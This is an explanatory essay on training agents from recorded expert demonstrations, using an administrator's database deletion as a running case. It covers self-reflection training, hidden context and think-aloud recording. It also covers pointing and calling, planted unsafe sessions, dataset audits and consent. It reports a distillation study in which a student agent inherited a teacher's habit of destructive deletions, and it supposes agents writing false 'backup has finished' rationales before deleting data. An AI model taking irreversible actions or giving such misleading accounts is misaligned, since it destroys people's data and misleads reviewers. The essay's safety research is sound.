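A demonstration shows what the expert did but none of the options she rejected. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill this gap by having the agent try some alternatives. Their self-reflection method works as follows:

1. At each step of an expert's recording, the untrained agent proposes a few other actions.
2. The software carries out the expert's action and each alternative, and saves what happens next.
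3. The same model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better.
4. Training teaches the agent to produce the explanation and then the expert's action.

In the team's shopping example, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the agent proposes a $30 red one. The explanation for choosing the blue shirt is that the red one exceeds the customer's $20 budget, a consideration the agent can apply to other purchases.

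The method beat plain imitation in all eight test environments with all three models. With the largest model, the success rate rose from 17.2% to 32.2% in travel planning and from 47.3% to 58.2% in a simulated online shop.

Training on rationales lowered success when a model wrote them without trying alternatives to the expert's actions. The success rate fell from 47.3% to 25.0% in the shop and from 80.5% to 74.2% in simulated household tasks. Zhang and colleagues think these rationales contained invented facts. Other reconstructed reasoning may have the same problem, because the model that writes it is often given only the expert's actions.

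*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) also compares the expert's action with an alternative, but doesn't give the agent an explanation to copy. The agent sees the two actions in random order, reasons in its own words and picks one. Reinforcement learning rewards it for picking the expert's. The agent then trains by ordinary imitation, so the finished agent proposes actions directly. Across three benchmarks and two models, adding the comparison stage raised scores by an average of 5.85 points compared with imitation alone.

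The self-reflection method was less dependable in their tests. With one model it scored about the same as plain imitation on household tasks (86.4% against 85.7%), but with the other it scored 20 points lower (42.6% against 62.6%). The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, but the result at least suggests that copying explanations doesn't help every model.

To test whether the reasoning itself mattered, Liu and colleagues also trained one version of the agent to choose between the same pairs of actions without reasoning first, and gave every version the same further training. In simulated science experiments, the version that reasoned scored 34.6, the one that didn't scored 28.1, and an agent that had skipped the comparison stage scored 30.5. The pattern was similar in the online shop, though the version without reasoning did slightly better on unfamiliar household tasks.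 In a separate test, giving the trained agent a plausible but wrong argument cut its accuracy at choosing between actions from 86.5% to 50.8%, which shows that the reasoning affected its choices.

There is similar evidence from robotics. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary demonstrations don't explain why an expert chose a step or how she recovered from a mistake. They trained models to reason before instructing a simulated robot, and these outperformed models that had only imitated the instructions. The reasoning models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

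These scores all measure whether the agent finished its task, not how much harm it avoided, so an agent could improve on every one of them without becoming less likely to delete the wrong directory.

Learning from rejected actions might even make an agent less careful if it trains on the administrator's recordings. Suppose the untrained agent proposes querying the backup system at the point where she deleted the directory. The software tries both actions. The deletion frees disk space and the query doesn't, so the model has to explain why deleting at once was better. *Agentic Critical Training* would likewise reward the agent for choosing the deletion over the query. Both methods assume that the expert's action is usually the better one. Her deletion was better because she already knew about the backup, but an agent that doesn't know about it should choose the query.

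Trying the alternatives would not reveal the mistake, because the loss appears only when somebody needs the files.

### Experiments with destructive actions

No published experiment appears to have compared how agents trained with and without reasons handle destructive commands. The closest is *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), which is about how a tendency to delete things passes from one model to another.

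The team trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts readily, then had it do 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories. They discarded every recording that contained a word like "delete" or "remove" and trained a student model on the rest. The student then faced tasks such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or do something reversible. Its first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. When the actions took effect in a simulated environment, 33.9% of the student's sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. On the first measure, results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

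The teacher in this experiment was a model, so the result doesn't show that a human administrator's habits would pass to an agent in the same way. It is more relevant to reconstructed reasoning, because the model that writes the reasons might pass on habits that nobody could detect by reading those reasons. The experiment also shows that a developer can't rely on removing the deletions from the training data to make an agent cautious.

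### A reason that refers to an unseen fact

In the experiments where reasons helped, the agent usually had access to the facts behind those reasons. The shopper's budget was in the request, and the email agent could read the messages that tempted it. For the database deletion, the most important fact was the colleague's remark, which the agent has no access to.

Suppose a developer interviews the administrator about every session and adds her true reason before each command. Training now penalises the model for getting either the reason or the action wrong:

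− log p(c, a | o) = − log p(c | o) − log p(a | o, c)

Here c is the reason, and o and a are again the recorded text and the action. The reasons help through the last term, from which the model learns that she deletes the directory when the backup has finished and stops when it has failed. It could never learn this from the commands alone. If someone tells the agent that tonight's backup failed, it will probably leave the directory alone.

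If nobody gives the agent the reason, it has to write one itself, and the first term on the right determines what it writes. The averaging result applies to the reason as it did to the command, so the agent will write "the backup has finished" in 98% of its runs, whether or not that is true, and then delete the directory. It will make as many wrong deletions as an agent trained without reasons, and its transcripts will also contain false assurances that could mislead anyone reviewing its work.

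A different kind of reason could prevent this. If the training example included the reason "I need to know whether the backup has finished, and I can't see that here", the natural next action would be to query the backup system or ask someone. The agent could truthfully write that sentence whenever it lacked the information. But the developer couldn't get that reason by asking the administrator for hers, because she already knew about the backup before she started typing.

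## How can demonstrations be recorded so that more of the caution shows?

The recordings never show the administrator finding out about the backup, because she already knew about it. A developer planning new recordings can change what the recorder saves, ask people to talk through their work, or alter the job so that they have to look things up. Each option reveals different checks, and those that reveal the most also interfere most with the work.

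### Saving more of the situation

The easiest improvement is to save the server's name, the working directory and the output with every command. The recorder should also save the command after the shell has replaced its variables. Once a user has typed `set -x`, Bash prints each command in this expanded form before running it, so a recording of the output would contain `rm -rf /srv/pg_old` as well as the line with `$OLD`.

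Recording on-screen details such as the server's name helps with checks that administrators make by reading the screen, but the agent must also get those details when it works. If every training example gives the server's name and the agent's own terminal doesn't, the agent will lack information for the check that it had in training.

The extra text costs little to store, but it can be sensitive. Output may include customers' data, and `set -x` prints any password that a command takes from a variable.

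Chat messages and tickets (written requests that staff use to track jobs) can supply some of the hidden context. Software could pick out messages from the previous few days that mention the server or directory, and the administrator could mark the ones she relied on. The example should include only messages she had read before pressing Enter, because a "backup's done" message that arrived ten minutes after the deletion would make a reckless act look justified.

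None of these methods records one colleague telling another in the kitchen that the backup worked. An employer could ask staff to confirm backups in the ticket instead, which would also help whoever takes over the job the next day.

### Getting people to speak

Thinking aloud could reveal checks that leave nothing on the screen, such as remembering who owns a directory. It seems to slow people a little without changing how they solve problems, at least with arithmetic puzzles. Analysing the speech used to be the bigger problem. Wurgaft and colleagues took over eight hours to turn 50 of their recordings into diagrams of the players' reasoning by hand. At that pace, all 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the whole set in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders less closely than they agreed with each other.

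Researchers can ask administrators to think aloud as they work, though keeping them talking is hard. In *PointAloud*, Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals to adapt an apartment floor plan for childcare while thinking aloud. Their program turned the speech into short notes and pinned each to the part of the plan where the mouse pointer had been. A similar tool for administrators could attach each remark to the command on the screen.

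The program also showed brief prompts beside the pointer, about 75 per person in 15 minutes. People replied to fewer than five on average, and two of the 12 participants gave 36 of the 57 replies. They also didn't speak more than they did with a plain live transcript, although they were told to think aloud both times. One participant called thinking out loud "a little bit of a vulnerable thing to do" and had worried that the system would judge them.

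Prompts can also add checks that the person wasn't going to make. A participant who saw a reminder about load-bearing walls said "Oh, yeah" and began to consider them. That may improve the floor plan, but in a demonstration the caution would have come from the software, and an agent that copied the demonstration wouldn't get the reminder. The recording should therefore include the prompts, so that developers can tell prompted checks from unprompted ones.

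In *CLEARFAIRY*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that asked questions only where an explanation was missing or thin. It listened to 12 interface designers as they worked and placed each question on the relevant part of the design. By the assistant's own assessment, 83.2% of the designers' decisions ended up with a strong explanation, compared with 13.9% when they only thought aloud. A strong explanation had to refer to the situation, earlier knowledge or the alternatives. The designers also reported that the questions drew out decisions that felt too natural to think of explaining, and years of practice tend to hide checks of this kind.

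The same component controlled when questions were asked and evaluated the results. In an earlier test, its judgments had matched those of human judges about 80% of the time. A strong explanation could also be false. Designers worked slightly more slowly, making 1.8 decisions a minute instead of 2.1, but they didn't find the work more demanding.

When an administrator is about to delete something, the assistant might ask, "How do you know this is safe to remove?" Asking before the administrator presses Enter suits a developer who wants careful examples, because the question may prompt a new check and save somebody's data. Asking just after the command finishes is more useful to a developer who wants to know how people normally work, because the answer is better evidence of what the administrator had been relying on.

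The assistant's suggested reasons would be risky here. It based them on people's earlier answers to save them from repeating themselves, and the designers accepted 85% of them, some after changes. An administrator who explained on Tuesday that a colleague had confirmed the backup might be offered the same reason on Wednesday, when nobody had confirmed anything, and accept it with a click. For commands that can't be undone, she should have to answer without a suggestion.

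Working in pairs gets administrators to talk without any software. Two administrators who ask each other "are you sure?", as Haber and Bailey saw at IBM, say some of their hidden context aloud because the other person may not know it. This doubles the staff time, and two people who know the system equally well can leave the same things unsaid or make the same mistake. A better partner might be an administrator from another team who sees only what the recorder captures and must agree before anything is deleted. Anything that partner has to ask about is probably missing from the recording.

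Developers shouldn't simply copy all this speech into the training examples as reasons for the agent to give, because the agent would repeat those reasons whether or not they were true. The transcripts are more useful for finding out which facts people rely on, so that the next recordings can show someone looking those facts up.

### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers already make some of their otherwise silent checks visible and audible. In pointing and calling, a worker looks at an object, points to it with an outstretched arm and names what is being checked. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the worker then raises the hand to the ear while considering whether things are really in order, before swinging it down with a call of "yoshi!" ("good!"). The call can also include what the worker sees, such as "Valve open!" (The Japan Times, 2008). New York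 subway conductors have used a version since 1996, according to Flight Safety Australia (2018).

The purpose is to prevent errors, and the best-known evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. People doing a simple task pressed the wrong button this often:

| Method | Wrong presses per 100 |
|---|---|
| No special precaution | 2.38 |
| Calling only | 1.0 |
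| Pointing only | 0.75 |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 |

Together, the two actions cut errors by 84%. Calling alone, which a microphone can record, cut them by 58%. These figures come from one laboratory task, so they don't predict how many wrong deletions the method would prevent.

Later experiments tested why it works. In Haga (2007), *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, 20 students compared shapes on a screen, and half of them pointed at each shape. The eyes of those who pointed reached the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others. The task was deliberately easy, and both groups got nearly everything right. In the last trial, the first shape had a small gap at one corner. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed the gap, and so did two of the ten who didn't point. So pointing is good evidence that someone looked, but an administrator could point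 at `db1` in her prompt and still read it as `db2`.

Pointing and calling may help most when people have to keep switching between rules. In *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* (2013), 20 people had to apply one of three rules to pairs of digits. When the rule could change from one trial to the next, they responded faster if they pointed at the cue and called it out. Their accuracy stayed the same and the task didn't feel harder. An administrator who moves between test and production servers all day has to switch in a similar way.

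At a terminal, calling out the server's name would be more useful than calling "server good", because the recording would then contain the name the administrator believed she had read, and software could compare it with the real one. She could also type the name, for example when a script requires it before deleting anything. Typing gives the model an action to copy and needs no microphone.

The habit of pointing and calling may not last without some enforcement. Hamaguchi (2021), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, watched 70 tasks that required it at a building site in Osaka and didn't see it once. Hurry can weaken the habit too. Kajita (2017), in *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, found that it still prevented errors under time pressure, but the gestures seem to have become quicker and people apparently stopped paying attention to them. An administrator could likewise type the server's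 name from habit without looking at the prompt. A model trained on hundreds of such sessions would learn to type the name as a routine step, unless some sessions showed what happens when the name is wrong.

### Sessions in which the check changes the outcome

If no check in the data finds a problem, training can teach the agent to run checks but not to act on the results. The agent needs examples in which a check found a problem and the expert stopped, but these are rare in ordinary work. If conditions are unsafe in 2% of sessions, a developer who records 200 sessions should expect four unsafe ones. With 50 sessions, the chance of recording none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

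Even four cases are little evidence of how reliably an expert notices failures. Someone who notices only half of all failed backups would catch all four one time in 16.

The developer can instead plant unsafe conditions on copies of the servers, for example in a quarter of 200 test sessions, which gives about 50 cases. If the operators catch 45, the developer has 45 examples of a check that prevented harm and an estimate that these operators miss roughly one in ten. The other five recordings show experts making a dangerous mistake, so the developer should count them as errors and exclude them from the examples to copy.

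The planted conditions should vary between sessions. If every planted problem were a failed backup, the agent might learn to check only backups. The backup could have failed or finished without including the old directory, the terminal could be connected to the main server, `$OLD` could point to the live database, or a monthly job could still need the files. With these five kinds, each would appear about ten times.

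Planting unsafe cases without recording the checks would help very little, because a model trained on the recordings would only learn to stop at random in about a quarter of its runs. If the recordings include the result of each check, the model can learn to go ahead when the result is safe and stop when it isn't, and the artificially high share of unsafe cases does much less harm.

Operators may take less care in staged sessions than in real ones because nobody depends on the copied servers, or more care because they suspect a trap. Telling them that some sessions contain problems, without saying which, would be fair but makes suspicion more likely. The developer can measure the overall effect by comparing how often operators check in staged and real work. If they query the backup system before 90% of staged deletions and 15% of real ones, the staged sessions are a poor record of how the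 team usually works. Those sessions may still be the better training data, since the agent is meant to copy the checking.

The developer should also keep real sessions that end without a deletion, and label the administrator's decision to stop as correct. That decision has to be recorded as an action, because behaviour cloning learns only from actions. She could end the session by writing in the ticket, "Not deleting today. Last night's backup failed." When she deletes the directory the next day, the developer should link the two sessions in the dataset.

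Some people abandon tasks because of lunch or a fire drill rather than caution. The recorder could prompt for a reason whenever a session ends early, and one sentence would be enough to tell the difference.

### Starting without the answer

The developer could also give the job to operators who don't know whether the backup has finished. They would get the same written request and tools as the agent. If they needed to ask a colleague something, they would use a chat window that the recorder saves.

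The maze and robot experiments by Zisselman and colleagues suggest that this would help the agent with servers it hasn't seen before. They also derive an upper limit on how far a clone's results fall short of the best possible. One part of it, which concerns new tasks, grows in proportion to

√(I / m)

Here I measures how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task, and m is the number of different tasks in the data. Recording four times as many tasks, or cutting the demonstrator's information to a quarter, halves this part of the limit. The result rests on simplifying assumptions and adds a penalty if the demonstrators perform worse without the information. It gives no reason to hide a fact that demonstrators could not discover for themselves.

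An administrator who knows that the backup has finished can't deliberately forget it, so an employer would have to record someone from another team or prepare a server that is new to everyone. Both options make the sessions slower, and an outsider will lack the local knowledge that made the original expert worth recording. The best person to record may be an experienced administrator who knows this kind of database well but has never worked on this server.

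That would also correct the misleading rate of checking, because operators who start without the answer and always look it up would query the backup system in every session instead of in 15% of them.

### The deletion as a good demonstration

In a demonstration of the old database directory case, the operator might start with a ticket containing a request for 200 GB of space on the standby and a suggestion to remove the old directory. She knows nothing else about the server's condition.

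1. She types `# expect the standby, db2`. The shell ignores a line that begins with `#`, but the recording keeps it.
2. She runs `hostname` and then asks the database itself whether it is running as a standby, in case the name is misleading.
3. She prints the value of `$OLD` and gets `/srv/pg_old`. She lists the directory and measures its size.
4. She runs `lsof +D /srv/pg_old` to see whether any program has files open there. Nothing does, but a monthly job wouldn't show up, so she also asks the directory's owner in the ticket and waits for the reply.
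5. She queries the backup system for the time, size and contents of the latest backup, and restores one file from it to a temporary directory to make sure that it works.
6. She writes in the ticket that she is deleting the directory because the backup includes it and the owner no longer needs it, and that she would have left it alone if either had been untrue.
7. She runs `hostname` again, since she may have changed windows while waiting, and then types `rm -rf /srv/pg_old` with the full path.
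8. She runs `df -h` to confirm that the space is free, and checks that the standby is still copying the main database.

The comment in the first step matters because it records which name she expects `hostname` to print. Without it, the recording would show only the actual name, not the one she was checking it against.

The dataset should also include a second version of this session, with the same ticket but an empty latest backup. The two recordings are the same until the fifth step. In the second version, she then reports the failed backup in the ticket and deletes nothing. A model trained on both can learn that the next action depends on the result of the backup check.

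This takes much longer than typing one line, and few administrators would do all of it every time. They would skip some steps because they already knew the answers. The agent usually won't have those answers, and it can run most of these commands in seconds.

### Auditing a dataset

A developer who has bought or collected recordings can estimate how much caution they contain by interviewing the operators about a sample. This could work as follows:

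1. Choose perhaps 40 sessions at random from those that include a command that is hard to undo, and interview the operators within a day or so.
2. Let each operator watch the recording and say what she checked before the command, how she checked it, and what she would have done if the answer had been different.
3. Give the same recording to a reviewer who hasn't heard the interview, and ask for a list of every check that the recording shows, with its result.
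4. Count the share of the operators' checks that the reviewer also found.

If the operators describe 120 checks and the reviewer finds 48 of them, the recordings show 40% of the reported checks. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points if the checks were independent. It will be larger in practice, because checks from the same session tend to be visible or hidden together.

The developer should also report a separate figure for each kind of check, such as checks of server names or backups. A dataset could show 40% of all checks but none of the backup checks, and a reader who saw only the overall figure would miss the gap that leads to lost data.

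The 40% could be wrong in either direction. Operators will forget checks that have become automatic, and most of those are probably missing from the recording too, so the true share may be lower. They may also claim checks they didn't make, in which case the true share may be higher. It would be worth having someone sit beside the operators in a few of the sessions and keep a separate list.

Another test doesn't rely on memory. The developer takes pairs of planted sessions, one safe and one unsafe, and cuts each recording just before the operator either goes ahead or stops. An experienced administrator who wasn't there then judges which session was safe. If she does no better than chance, the recordings probably lack the facts that the decision depended on, and a model trained on them would have the same difficulty.

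### Privacy and consent

An audit depends on people admitting when they skipped a check. They are unlikely to admit it if their manager will read the answers, so the employer should promise to keep the interviews out of performance reviews.

Meta's experience suggests that a promise to limit how recordings are used may not be enough. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the company told staff its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers and that it wouldn't use the data for anything else. After the protests, Meta also let staff request an exemption. Neither step protected the recordings from the security lapse that halted the programme.

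Exemptions from recording, like pauses in it, could remove some of the most careful work from the dataset, because the people most likely to ask for an exemption may be those who handle the most sensitive systems or worry most about security.

Much of the conflict comes from recording everyone all the time. The methods in this section mostly need only a few hundred sessions from paid volunteers, working on copied servers with invented customer data and temporary passwords. A captured password or a full screen recording does little harm in that setting. Keystroke logging still adds too little to be worth turning on.

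The real sessions used for comparison and auditing need more protection. Staff should be able to review a recording and delete parts of it before anyone else sees it. Each deletion should leave a mark, so that nobody mistakes the gap for a time when the operator did nothing. Chat is harder to handle, because the colleague who wrote "backup's done" never agreed to be recorded. The developer could ask that colleague for permission to use the message, or replace it with a note that someone confirmed the backup in writing at 14:10.
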